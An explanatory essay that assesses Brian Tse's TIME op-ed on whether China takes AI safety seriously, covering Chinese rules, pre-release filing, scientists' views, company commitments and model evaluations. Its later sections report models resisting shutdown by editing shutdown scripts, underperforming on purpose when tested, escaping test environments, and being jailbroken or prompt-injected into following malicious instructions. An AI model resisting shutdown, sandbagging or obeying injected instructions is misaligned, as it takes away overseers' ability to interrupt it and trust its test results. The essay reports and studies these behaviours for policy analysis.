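# Brian Tse's TIME op-ed "China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S."

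## What does the op-ed argue, and whom does it answer?

"China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S." is an op-ed published by TIME on 13 August 2025. Brian Tse, who wrote it, is the founder and chief executive of Concordia AI, a social enterprise in Beijing that works on AI safety standards, company practice and international dialogue. Tse disputes a common American argument for leaving AI unregulated, which is that China ignores the technology's dangers and so the United States must not dwell on them. He answers that China's leaders have made AI safety a political priority. He also calls it a missed opportunity that the two governments let their talks on AI risk lapse.

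The dangers at issue come mostly from frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A catastrophic risk is the risk that such models cause very large harm, possibly across borders, for example by helping with biological weapons or a major cyberattack. Three weeks before Tse's article appeared, OpenAI warned that its new ChatGPT Agent might "meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm", as Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) reported. Another catastrophic risk is loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human control and people cannot readily stop them. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty*, describes the extreme version, an AI so powerful that no human could keep it from reaching goals that may be harmful.

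### Tse and Concordia AI

Tse has worked on AI in both China and the West. In *Chinese AI*, a September 2025 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, he told the American podcast host Nathan Labenz that he started in AI about ten years earlier, at Tsinghua University and in deep-learning hardware. He then went to Britain to work on governance at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group that began at the University of Oxford. Around 2019 he advised OpenAI, as an outsider, on the social implications of early language models such as GPT-2 and on how to release them. Back in Beijing, he helped the Beijing Academy of AI write one of the first sets of AI ethics principles from a Chinese institution, and he founded Concordia at about the same time. The Singapore Conference on AI's contributor note, *Brian TSE* (2025), adds that he was an investment banker at J.P. Morgan before he turned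 to AI safety, and that he was still a policy affiliate of the Centre in April 2025.

Concordia takes part in the committees that set China's national AI standards, advises government bodies, and helps developers with their safety practice. Concordia and Shanghai AI Lab, a research institute with a leading role in Chinese standard-setting, wrote a framework for managing severe risks from frontier models. Concordia also convenes experts in China and in Singapore, where it has a second office. Foreign readers know it best for its English-language research: the report *State of AI Safety in China*, with editions in 2023, 2024 and 2025, and the newsletter *AI Safety in China*. In July 2026 it launched the second version of a platform for monitoring frontier-model risks.

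The op-ed grew out of the 2025 report. Tse told Labenz that he pitched the op-ed to an editor at TIME because he wanted people abroad to know how much was going on in China, and to reach them with policy recommendations. He and his colleague Kwan Yee Ng had already presented its thesis in May 2024, before the second Trump administration, on the Carnegie Council podcast *The State of AI Safety in China*. The podcast's summary describes Chinese AI safety as much more advanced than outsiders generally appreciate and concludes that international coordination is "quite possible".

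Tse takes part in the system he describes, so he knows the Chinese process at first hand, but he also has working relations with the officials and companies whose seriousness he vouches for. Treating Concordia as a Chinese version of an American advocacy group could be misleading. After later travelling to China, Labenz concluded in The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* that the country has no equivalent of the American nonprofit sector, in which a few people can persuade one rich donor and then pursue an unpopular idea for a decade.

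### The view Tse attacks

Tse opens with a line in quotation marks that he attributes to "U.S. policy and tech circles": "China doesn't care about AI safety—so why should we?" He names no one who holds this view in the opening, which Concordia AI's *Op-Ed* reprints, and a sceptical reader might wonder whether anyone really holds it in that form.

Labenz heard the view that the op-ed disputes at The Curve, a 2025 AI conference in Berkeley. He reports that many discussions there, including some with technical staff at frontier developers, started from the premise that China would never slow its AI development, and in some cases from the premise that "China doesn't care about AI safety". He says people used these premises to justify fast scaling, military partnerships and the export controls that keep advanced chips from China.

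A more common public version of the argument makes no claim about Chinese attitudes. *The Need for Tech Regulation Beyond U.S.-China Rivalry* (Thibaut, January 2025) describes technology executives who warned that regulation and antitrust action against large firms would keep American AI companies from out-innovating China and so weaken national security. A person can accept that argument and still believe that Beijing worries a great deal about AI. Tse combines the two positions, describing American supporters of racing who fear that regulation means falling behind, assume that China will not hold back, and therefore conclude that moving fast is safer. Evidence of Chinese concern answers only the assumption that China will not hold back.

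Both rest on a theory of what the race is for. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces this theory to ideas that spread in American policy circles after ChatGPT's release: that artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with broadly human-level abilities, was close, would arrive suddenly, and would give lasting dominance to whoever built it first. Officials under President Biden concluded from these ideas that the United States had to stop China from building AGI first, and they tried to do so by limiting its access to advanced chips. The race view therefore had support in both parties well before Tse wrote his op-ed.

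By August 2025, the race for AI dominance was also official U.S. policy. The White House had released its AI Action Plan on 23 July, three weeks before the op-ed. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #60*, the plan came out of an executive order that President Trump had signed in January. The newsletter (*AISN #60* on the Effective Altruism Forum) objects to the plan's reasoning. It argues that the benefits of general-purpose technologies have historically spread across borders, so the real motive for the race is the balance of power between the United States and China. It grants that there are reasons to worry about AI development under Chinese dominance, but argues that a race for American dominance creates its own risks.

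American companies had no federal obligation to test a model before release. Labenz cited xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which launched Grok 4 just as the previous version was publicly calling itself "MechaHitler." Nobody in government had the power to delay the launch. Labenz added that leading American developers voluntarily did roughly as much testing as the Chinese rules required.

### The argument, step by step

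The opening paragraphs and Tse's statements elsewhere yield an argument of five steps.

1. The Chinese leadership gives AI safety a high priority. Tse's phrase is that safety is "a prerequisite" for development and no constraint on it.
2. An American race without rules is therefore not the safer bet. Its main excuse is false, and speed itself depends on control.
3. The gravest risks threaten both countries. Tse told Labenz that leading Chinese and Western scientists already agree that loss of control is a serious issue.
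4. The two governments have stopped discussing these risks. They last met on the subject in May 2024, and although officials on both sides hinted that September at a second round, none took place under Biden.
5. The United States should talk to China again, and should take safety as seriously at home as the article's title demands.

Tse offers most of his evidence for the first step, in quick succession:

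- Ding Xuexiang, a vice-premier and the most senior official in charge of science and technology, told the World Economic Forum at Davos in January 2025 that a driver needs working brakes before he can accelerate with confidence. In the same speech, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*, Ding called unchecked global competition in AI a "gray rhino", a likely danger that people neglect.
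- In April 2025 President Xi Jinping chaired a study session of the Politburo, the Communist Party's top 24 officials, on AI and its "unprecedented" risks.
- The National Emergency Response Plan lists AI safety beside pandemics and cyberattacks.
- Regulators demand safety assessments of generative AI before release, and had recently taken more than 3,500 non-compliant AI products off the market.
- China issued more national AI standards in the first half of 2025 than in the three years before it.
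- The number of Chinese technical papers on frontier AI safety more than doubled in a year.

Two agencies are responsible for much of this. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates online content and data and reviews public generative AI services before their release. TC260 is the national committee that writes cybersecurity standards, including those for AI. The op-ed links its figure for removed products to a CAC notice, its count of standards to Concordia's own report, and its items on Ding, the Politburo and the emergency plan to Chinese government pages. Where Tse calls the American view "wrong", he links to an earlier TIME article, *How China's New AI Rules Could Affect U.S. Companies* (Henshall, 2023).

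Labenz asked Tse why a study session should count as evidence, since the White House also holds meetings and little may follow from them. Tse replied that study sessions tell local officials, investors and companies what the leadership wants, and that the direction it sets can hold for years or decades, whereas an American executive order may not survive the next election. He conceded that the signal does not guarantee well-coordinated action.

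### What Tse recommends

Of the op-ed's recommendations, renewed dialogue follows most directly from its opening, which complains that talks have lapsed. When Labenz asked how two powers that distrust each other could reach a stable arrangement, Tse referred to the recommendations in his TIME article and then set out a strategy with three pillars.

Tse's first proposal is a set of concrete red lines, or agreed limits on what frontier models may be able to do. These would rule out, for example, systems that could spread weapons of mass destruction, copy themselves, or improve themselves until people can no longer understand or control them. The second is continuous testing for early signs that a model is nearing a red line, with shared protocols for governments and leading companies to exchange the most relevant results. This would build trust by technical means, since each side would learn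 something useful without having to take the other's intentions on faith. The third is a set of emergency protocols that settle in advance how to respond when a model crosses a threshold, for example with stronger security or mandatory human oversight. The three proposals resemble his call at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, recorded by Concordia AI, for international consensus, testing and countermeasures for the biggest risks.

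The red lines are the weakest part of Tse's plan because they are open to an objection he made to someone else's. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang had proposed that the great powers deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage a rival's project. Tse objected that nuclear deterrence works because everyone can detect a nuclear test or a missile launch, while AI has no such visible trigger. He cited a well-known graph showing that the length of tasks AI systems can complete was then doubling about every seven months, and asked which point on it would count as the start of an intelligence explosion. His own red lines also need a defined threshold. Shared testing would partly provide one by defining "dangerous" as a score on an agreed test, but only for models that their makers submit and report on honestly. A false alarm would at least do less harm under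 Tse's plan, since it would lead to a phone call or a safeguard rather than an attack on a data centre.

### How much depends on the claim about China

Even if Tse is wrong and Chinese leaders care about AI only as a threat to censorship and public order, its risks would still cross borders, as an engineered pathogen would. The U.S.-China talks would still have lapsed. Americans would also still have reason to regulate American models, whose failures would reach them first.

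If China were careless about AI safety, Tse's call for cooperation would have to be narrower. A crisis line would still make sense, because enemies can run one and a rival's carelessness is a good reason to have it. Tse cites the Pugwash conferences as a precedent. Scientists from hostile blocs discussed nuclear weapons there from 1957 onwards. But agreeing on red lines and exchanging test results would require a partner that wants to observe the limits at home.

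If Tse could no longer tell Americans that China is also taking precautions, he would lose half of his argument that racing is not the safer bet. He could still say that a country gains nothing by winning the race with a system it cannot control. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University made a related point in May 2026. According to Concordia AI's summary, the harder each side seeks security through a technological lead, the less secure both may become, unless they adopt shared guardrails.

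The executives' fear that rules would make the United States lose the race needs a different answer, and the best one came after the op-ed. Carnegie Endowment (2026) pointed out that China largely caught up with the United States during four years in which it had the most extensive and burdensome AI regulations in the world. Heavy regulation and rapid progress can therefore go together. This answer holds even if Beijing cares only about content, because the rules began as protection for the censorship apparatus yet still forced companies to vet their training data and their models before release. However, Carnegie says plainly that regulation did not cause China to catch up and that Washington should not simply imitate Beijing, and nobody can know how fast Chinese firms would have moved without the rules.

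Even if Tse is right about China, his conclusion does not automatically follow, because a government can protect its own public from unsafe chatbots and still race for military or economic dominance. Labenz raised this as the objection that many American officials fall back on. In their view, whatever the Communist Party does at home, it cannot be trusted in the contest for power, so the United States must assume that China will build the most dangerous systems and must build them first. Tse replied that the best Chinese models come from private companies, which mostly release them openly for anyone to inspect, and that Chinese companies and policymakers talk far less than American ones about AGI as a finish line. He noted that the central government's AI Plus plan of August 2025 sets out how AI should serve science, industry and public administration without mentioning AGI or superintelligence.

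This is decent evidence about what China wants from AI now. Labenz pointed out that it is much weaker evidence about what China might be doing in secret, a worry he thought applied equally to both countries. Outsiders can examine a model that has been openly released, but they learn nothing from it about models that a company or an army has kept private.

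## Does the Chinese government act on catastrophic AI risk, or mainly on content?

China's binding AI rules deal mainly with content and social harm. Catastrophic risk comes up in leaders' speeches, emergency planning and voluntary guidance, and officials wrote about it more concretely in 2026 than they had when Tse published his op-ed. Tse lists speeches, plans and rules together, so readers have to check what each one requires.

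Translation makes this question harder to answer, because the Chinese word anquan (安全) covers both "safety" and "security", and official texts rarely specify which meaning applies. In China's main standard for generative AI, translators at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, chose "safety" in most places because the drafters mainly discuss accidents and unforeseen problems, not deliberate abuse, although the drafters' own English title uses "security".

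Anquan also covers things that English speakers would not call safety. In a draft standard on training data, it includes people's physical safety and the censorship of content critical of Communist Party rule, according to CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*. Concordia AI reported that a think tank with close ties to the security authorities counted developing AI more slowly than other countries as a national security risk. An official who calls AI anquan a priority may therefore be thinking of a rogue model, banned political content or a chip embargo.

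### Tse's evidence about the state

In context, Ding Xuexiang's Davos remark about brakes means what Tse says it means. Ding was denying that development and safety conflict, and he promised that China "will not engage in reckless international competition." But he was speaking to foreigners, and a warning against unrestrained competition also fits Chinese criticism of American export controls. The phrase "gray rhino" may be better evidence than the remark about brakes. Concordia AI notes that top officials rarely apply this label to a specific risk, and that its earlier uses in finance accompanied concrete government action.

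At a Politburo session in April 2025, Xi spoke of unprecedented opportunities as well as unprecedented risks, but the op-ed quotes only the risks. Tse mentioned both when he spoke to The Cognitive Revolution. He added that the official summary of the session went into more detail on safety than earlier high-level statements, with separate stages for monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

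Other party decisions support Tse's view. In July 2024, the Third Plenum, one of the party's most important meetings, called for a system to oversee AI safety. Tse's colleague Kwan Yee Ng noted in a 2024 talk, *AI Policy in China*, that the official study materials for that meeting, which Xi co-edited, class AI safety with biological security and natural disasters. This is good evidence that top leaders are paying attention to AI safety and that their concern goes beyond censorship, but these documents impose no duties on companies.

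The government released a revised National Emergency Response Plan in February 2025, replacing a version from 2005. The plan includes AI safety in a list of risks to monitor. Tse writes "pandemics" where Concordia AI's own newsletter lists "animal epidemics", along with cybersecurity and financial anomalies. Officials are meant to monitor the listed risks, but the list doesn't specify how to respond to them. TC260 supplied some of that detail in September 2025 in guidelines for grading and responding to AI incidents, but these do not explicitly address frontier risks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*.

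**The 3,500 products** are the weakest item. Tse calls them "non-compliant" but does not say which rules they broke. The number comes from a 2025 CAC campaign against AI misuse, whose targets included services that had skipped the filing procedure, apps that digitally undress people, and tools that clone a face or voice without consent. The campaign shows that the CAC enforces its rules, but it has no evident connection with catastrophic risk.

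Tse says China issued more national AI standards in six months than in the previous three years, but he doesn't give either count, and national AI standards need not be about safety. The batch did include China's first national standards on AI security, including one for generative AI services and another for training data. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* found that the final versions kept the drafts' focus on current harms rather than emerging frontier risks.

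In January 2025, TC260 published a draft map of 24 current and future standards. Some of those on cyberattack misuse already existed or were in development, but those on loss of control were only planned.

### How pre-deployment filing works

The op-ed's strongest evidence of state action is the requirement to assess generative AI before release. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require providers of public-facing services to conduct a security assessment, and TC260 wrote the technical document that companies use for it, according to the standards monitor SESEC. A national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), numbered GB/T 45654, has since replaced that document. The new standard took effect on 1 November 2025. Such standards are nominally voluntary, but a company that needs the regulator's approval has good reason to follow this one.

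For the maker of a public chatbot, the procedure runs roughly as follows:

1. The company screens its training data. Under the 2023 draft it had to blacklist any source in which more than 5% of the content was illegal or inappropriate, according to Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers*.
2. It tests the model against 31 listed risks in five categories.
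3. It creates test accounts for the cyberspace authorities in its province, whose officials then question the model themselves.
4. If the officials object to what they find, the company retrains the model and they test it again. This can take several rounds.
5. Once the CAC approves the model, the company can release it, and the model appears in a public register. Tse put the number of registered systems and versions at over 500 in September 2025.

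A company tests its model with 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of the answers must pass, according to a guide to the standard by Tech Jacks Solutions. The Carnegie Endowment's Matt Sheehan (2026) also gives 90% in *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China*. In a separate test, the model must refuse at least 95% of 300 questions that it should not answer. Tse told The Cognitive Revolution that at least 96% of a model's answers must be acceptable to the authorities, but he was probably thinking of the training data, for which the pass mark is 96% when reviewers check a sample of 4,000 items by hand.

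The questions show that the procedure is meant to check content. Sheehan describes thousands of them on "sensitive" political and social topics, from "incitement to subvert state power" to age discrimination. TC260's technical document of February 2024 also told providers to pay close attention to long-term risks, including deception, self-replication and help with biological or chemical weapons. But Ng pointed out that the document attached no concrete tests to these risks, and that the first draft of the national standard, in May 2024, did not specify them. A company can therefore complete the filing without measuring whether its model would help someone make a pathogen.

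Ng defends the system on the grounds that it could cover more risks. The CAC already keeps a register, requires self-assessments and has access to models before release. If it became worried about biological weapons, it could add them to the list of risks without a new law.

Even if the filing rules were expanded, their exemptions would limit them. The rules do not apply to a model that a company uses only for internal research or sells only to other businesses. These exemptions make sense for offensive chatbot answers, since the public never sees them, but they leave a large gap for loss of control. A developer may use its most capable model internally for months, perhaps on AI research, before any customer can use it.

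### The sceptics' case

Sorting China's measures by legal force gives the sceptics their best argument.

| Measure | Force | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, from 2021 | Binding | Social stability, control of information |
| Generative AI rules with filing, 2023 | Binding for public services | Political and social content |
| Labelling of AI-generated material, September 2025 | Binding | Deception of the public |
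| Rules on AI companions, 2026 | Binding | Minors, psychological harm |
| AI clause in the revised Cybersecurity Law, 2025 | Law, but no new duties for developers | General support for AI development and safety |
| Guidelines on AI agents, May 2026 | Guidance | Agents that misbehave or escape control |
| AI Safety Governance Frameworks, 2024 to 2026 | Guidance | All of the above, and catastrophic risk |
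| Davos speech, Politburo sessions, World AI Conference speeches | Political signals | Development, safety and human control |

The Chinese government's binding AI measures have expanded beyond censorship to include consumer protection. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports that regulators have banned AI partners for minors. Only non-binding guidance and speeches address catastrophic risk.

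A general AI law could change this, but China has not hurried to pass one. The government announced plans for one in 2023, but later legislative programmes were vaguer. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wants the central government to have explicit power to suspend the development of AI that could threaten human survival. He concedes that Chinese lawyers disagree about whether the country needs a comprehensive law. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the scholarly debate seems to have had limited influence on policy, and the CAC has preferred to work through TC260's annual frameworks.

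Sceptics also point to the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which leading Chinese universities, laboratories and think tanks launched in Paris in February 2025. Its founders call it China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. But the American and British institutes are government bodies that test models, while CnAISDA is a coalition of existing institutions, and its Chinese name literally means "network". In 2025 it had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no Chinese-language website, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. Many observers had expected the Third Plenum's call for oversight to produce a domestic testing body, but CnAISDA is a platform for talking to foreigners.

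Some of CnAISDA's members do test models, however, and an official of China's powerful planning commission has publicly confirmed that the government backs CnAISDA. Carnegie Endowment researchers considered its creation a significant victory for the Chinese experts who had long warned of catastrophic risk. Its creation is fair evidence that the government listens to these experts, but it does little to show that the state checks models for dangerous abilities.

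The sceptics' third piece of evidence comes from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry that helps write standards and run safety evaluations. In November 2025 it proposed ranking AI risks by severity, likelihood and technological maturity. It rated loss of control very high on severity but low on near-term likelihood, so gave it "medium-low" priority, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. CAICT still recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation. It also observed that Chinese evaluations mainly test whether models comply with domestic laws and values, while foreign ones focus more on frontier risks.

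CAICT's own testing had also narrowed. Its first safety benchmark, in April 2024, included topics such as a model's "appeal for power". The update for the first quarter of 2025 covered only hallucination, the tendency of models to make things up, according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. But by early 2026 a major state-backed testing institution had added frontier risks to its benchmark, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*.

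### What officials wrote in 2026

CAICT ranked loss of control low on the assumption that it was distant, but within a year TC260 was describing early signs of it. TC260 first included the danger in its 2024 framework, where it warned that AI might one day acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. In 2025 it added a scenario in which AI makes a sudden leap in intelligence, and a principle of "preventing loss of control", according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

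The third version came out on 14 September 2026. TC260 drafted it with research institutes and companies under the CAC's guidance, according to the official notice, Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) says that AI has begun to improve itself at an accelerating pace, and calls for vigilance about whether its speed and direction will exceed human foresight and control.

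The drafters also describe reported cases in which models refused to shut down and altered or disabled the shutdown script to finish a task. In others, models recognised that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse, or broke out of an isolated test environment into real outside systems to raise their scores. TC260 classifies this behaviour as an inherent risk of today's models and is concerned that people may lose the ability to interrupt a system or trust its test results. Safety researchers in the West share these concerns, and censorship does not explain them.

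The leadership and the regulator had made similar statements shortly before. In July 2026 Xi attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai for the first time and said that AI should "always remain under human control". Two months later, TC260 used almost the same words in its principle on preventing loss of control. This fits Tse's account of how signals from the leadership reach the bodies that write the details, although Premier Li Qiang had made the same point at the 2025 conference. On 10 September Concordia AI reported in its Brief #28 that China's AI regulator had flagged two risks, loss of control and the combination of AI with biology.

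Regulators have begun to turn some of this into instructions for developers. In joint guidelines on AI agents from May 2026, the CAC and other agencies told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from agents' improper behaviour. They named "operational loss of control" as a risk and wrote that users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions, according to The Straits Times.

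The framework is not binding. Carnegie Endowment researchers described the 2025 version as a possible preview of standards and regulations to come, and the same is probably true of its successor. On catastrophic risk, TC260 commits only to "actively study" norms on which countries could agree, and in the same passage it makes innovation and development the "first priority". The framework's list of risks also includes foreign export controls that could cut off China's supply of chips, which again shows how broad the term anquan is.

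Concern about loss of control also does not mean support for slowing down. Beijing has dismissed some American warnings as "fearmongering" and sees calls to slow AI as an attempt to hold China back, according to *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026). The day before TC260 released its framework, State Security Minister Chen Yixin wrote that advanced American models could endanger China's critical infrastructure. Officials who share this view may want both stronger safeguards and faster Chinese development.

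Tse's claim that AI safety is a political priority in China is therefore well supported, and the evidence for it was stronger in late 2026 than when he made it. But saying that the Chinese state regulates catastrophic risk would overstate the evidence, because none of the binding rules in the table requires developers to test for such risks or hold back models that pose them.

### Do the rules cost speed?

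American opponents of regulation worry less about what China's rules cover than about the harm similar rules would do at home. In May 2026, President Trump cancelled an order on testing new models hours before he was due to sign it, saying he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" over China. In June he signed a weaker version, with voluntary testing thirty days before release instead of ninety.

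Sheehan replies that China largely caught up under heavy regulation. His reply allows for the fact that the rules slowed Chinese companies at first. Some waited several months for approval, and others switched from generative AI to industrial uses. When the 2023 rules took effect, China's best models were already far behind the American ones, and the gap looked likely to grow. But by early 2025, DeepSeek had a model good enough to wipe hundreds of billions of dollars off American technology stocks.

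Sheehan attributes the recovery mostly to factors outside regulators' control, such as research talent and the engineering strength of firms like Alibaba. He likewise attributes America's partial return to the lead over the following year to its greater capital and computing power. But he also thinks the way China regulated AI helped it recover. Chinese officials issued narrow rules quickly, revised them often, and left many details to technical standards that companies helped write. The officials understood the technology only crudely when they began meeting companies about their algorithms in 2022. They learned a great deal from years of testing models with those companies, and enforcement became faster and more reasonable.

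This is a strong argument against the claim that mandatory testing before release must make a country fall behind in AI. It is weaker evidence about how much rules on catastrophic risk would burden developers. China was catching up using methods that others had largely worked out, and a country at the front may lose more from each month of delay. The Chinese rules also target what a chatbot says, which a company can often fix with filters and some retraining. A rule against releasing, or even training, a model with dangerous abilities could be a much greater burden, and China has not yet tried one.

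## Do Chinese developers and their models bear the claim out?

Chinese developers and their models only partly bear the claim out. Chinese researchers publish far more on frontier AI safety than they did in 2024, and several of the country's leading scientists have warned of severe risks for years. But the companies' safety promises are voluntary, and both foreign and Chinese testers have found that many Chinese models will help with tasks their safeguards should block.

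### Counting safety papers

Tse's claim that Chinese papers on frontier AI safety more than doubled in a year relies on a count by his own organisation, Concordia AI. The papers cover topics such as making models forget dangerous knowledge, the misuse of AI in biology and chemistry, and tests for "power-seeking" behaviour. In the May 2024 edition of *State of AI Safety in China*, Concordia gave an average of nearly 15 papers a month over the previous six months. Its figure was about 36 for June 2025 and 57 for April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026).

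Tse is roughly right on these numbers. Output grew to about 2.4 times its initial level between the first two measurements, though they are somewhat more than a year apart, and rose another 58% over the next ten months. The comparison is rough because the first figure is a six-month average, while the later ones are single-month totals that a conference deadline could push up.

The number of key research groups also rose, from 11 in 2024 to 28 in 2026. Shanghai AI Lab co-wrote about one paper in ten, so the growth does not come from a single institution. But 20 of the 28 groups are at universities, which makes the count weak evidence about the companies that build the models. Concordia counts only Chinese papers, so its figures can't be used to compare China with the United States. Because AI research of every kind has been growing, safety may not have gained a larger share of it.

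Nick Corvino, in a ChinaTalk essay that EconoTimes quotes, wrote that independent safety researchers have "basically no money". EconoTimes adds that nobody has published figures for their funding.

### What leading scientists say

A Substack essay, *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, follows three senior figures over several years, mostly through speeches and articles in Chinese. One of them, Huang Tiejun, chairs the Beijing Academy of AI. He wrote about a machine "superbrain" in 2015, co-wrote one of the first substantial Chinese papers on the dangers of AGI in 2021, and in 2023 signed the open letter calling for a six-month pause on training models larger than GPT-4. He later said it was better to speed up defences than to slow AI down. Yet his academy has not produced much safety research.

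Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab, has done more to act on his views. He argues that safety and capability should advance at the same rate, and his lab does much of China's best work on testing models for dangerous abilities. In March 2026 he became chair of TC260's new working group on AI safety, according to Concordia AI.

The third scientist, Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, said in 2022 that people had already lost control of AI systems while those systems were still rudimentary. At the time, he dismissed the danger of someone using AI to create weapons. He is also chief scientist of a company that sells AI security products, so he has a commercial reason to stress the problem.

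His Tsinghua colleague Zhang Yaqin takes weapons more seriously. In a December 2025 lecture, he said the threat of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse had risen from "low" to "medium", according to Concordia AI.

The Substack essay gives a good reason to doubt that these warnings are a show for foreigners. Most of the statements were in Chinese, for Chinese audiences, and nobody promoted them abroad. The essay also criticizes their substance, finding parts of Huang's 2021 paper confused and noting that Zhou's plan for safe AGI mostly points vaguely to areas of research. Some scientists may also speak up because they want to join an international class of far-sighted experts. Still, the concern seems real, and it began well before Tse's article. But none of the four runs one of the companies that make China's most widely used models.

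### What companies have promised and done

American developers' frontier safety policies provide a standard for comparison. In these policies, companies state when they will test their models for dangerous abilities and under what conditions they will halt development or release, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

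Chinese companies have mostly made their safety promises jointly. In February 2026, 13 of them signed commitments on the safety of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The AI Industry Alliance, a Chinese industry body, led the effort and also tests the cloud platforms that agents run on.

The nearest Chinese equivalent to a frontier safety policy is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia first published in 2025. It covers four kinds of risk: misuse, accidents, loss of control, and systemic risks that arise across society. For each danger, the framework asks where a model will run, who or what might cause harm with it, and which of the model's abilities would make that harm possible. The answers place the model in one of three zones:

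- **Green:** the developer can release the model and keep monitoring it.
- **Yellow:** the model has crossed an early-warning line, and the developer needs stronger safeguards and tighter control over its use.
- **Red:** the model has crossed an unacceptable threshold, and the developer should suspend development, release or both.

Shanghai AI Lab grades models with this framework. The clearest sign of interest from a major commercial developer is that Z.ai, a company that grew out of Tsinghua University, co-wrote a companion to it with Concordia. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to models that anyone can download. But co-writing the companion does not commit Z.ai to holding back a model that fails it.

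On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would delay publishing the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Selected security partners would test it first, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). This is probably the best company evidence for Tse's case, because Z.ai postponed the full release of its leading model over a frontier risk when no binding rule required it to.

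The delay had limits, though. Z.ai had deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities, and its skill at exploiting them grew further than the company intended, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The article also lists subscriptions and paid online access as available while the weights were still to come. Tse and colleagues describe a release in stages, first to partners, then more widely, and finally as open weights, but the partners-only stage must have been short, if it ever kept ordinary customers out.

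In October Concordia AI reported that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had a new safety department and that the Kimi models, made by the Beijing company Moonshot AI, now gave less help with cyber offence. How much the department matters depends on whether it can stop a launch.

### How the models perform in tests

Shanghai AI Lab published the broadest Chinese test, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, in July 2025, three weeks before the op-ed. It covered 18 models, and the eight Chinese ones all came from Alibaba or DeepSeek. The tasks included finding hidden data on a server, spotting errors in a laboratory procedure, and changing someone's opinion through conversation.

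| Risk area | Result in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cyber offence | All green |
| Uncontrolled AI research and development | All green |
| Self-replication | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Strategic deception and scheming | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most yellow |
| Biological and chemical risks | Yellow not ruled out for most models |
| Collusion between AI agents | No zone assigned |

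No model reached the red zone, but newer models scored worse on safety in cyber offence, persuasion and collusion. A model can get a green result because it isn't capable enough to be dangerous, so the result is not necessarily a credit to the developer.

The laboratory returned to five of the areas in February 2026. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 newer models, again including eight Chinese ones, this time from six companies. It did not update the tests on biology and chemistry, where the 2025 result had been least certain. The researchers found that a model could become dishonest across unrelated subjects when only 1% to 5% of its training data was flawed. They also found that reminding agents to be safe gave only superficial protection when the agents could add to their own memory and tools as they worked.

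American government testers looked more directly at safeguards. In September 2025 CAISI, the US body that tests AI models, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Two of its results are bad for DeepSeek:

- In simulated tasks, agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely as American frontier models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task.
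- When testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests. The American models complied with 8%.

CAISI did not publish these results in a neutral spirit. President Trump's AI Action Plan required it to evaluate Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the findings as proof that "American AI dominates". According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, the testers ran DeepSeek's downloadable weights on their own machines, so the results leave out any filters in DeepSeek's online service. This makes them a fair test of what people can download, but less so of what most users of DeepSeek's app see. Even so, a gap between 94% and 8% is too large for presentation to explain. One of the four American models, OpenAI's gpt-oss, also has open weights, so openness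 alone probably does not explain the gap either.

Later tests don't show whether the gap has closed. CAISI examined Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025, but reported on its abilities, censorship and popularity, not on its safeguards. In July 2026, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute tested the next version, Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. In a simulated attack on a company network with no active defenders, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, against 28.5 for the best American models, and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so the comparison doesn't show how well those safeguards work.

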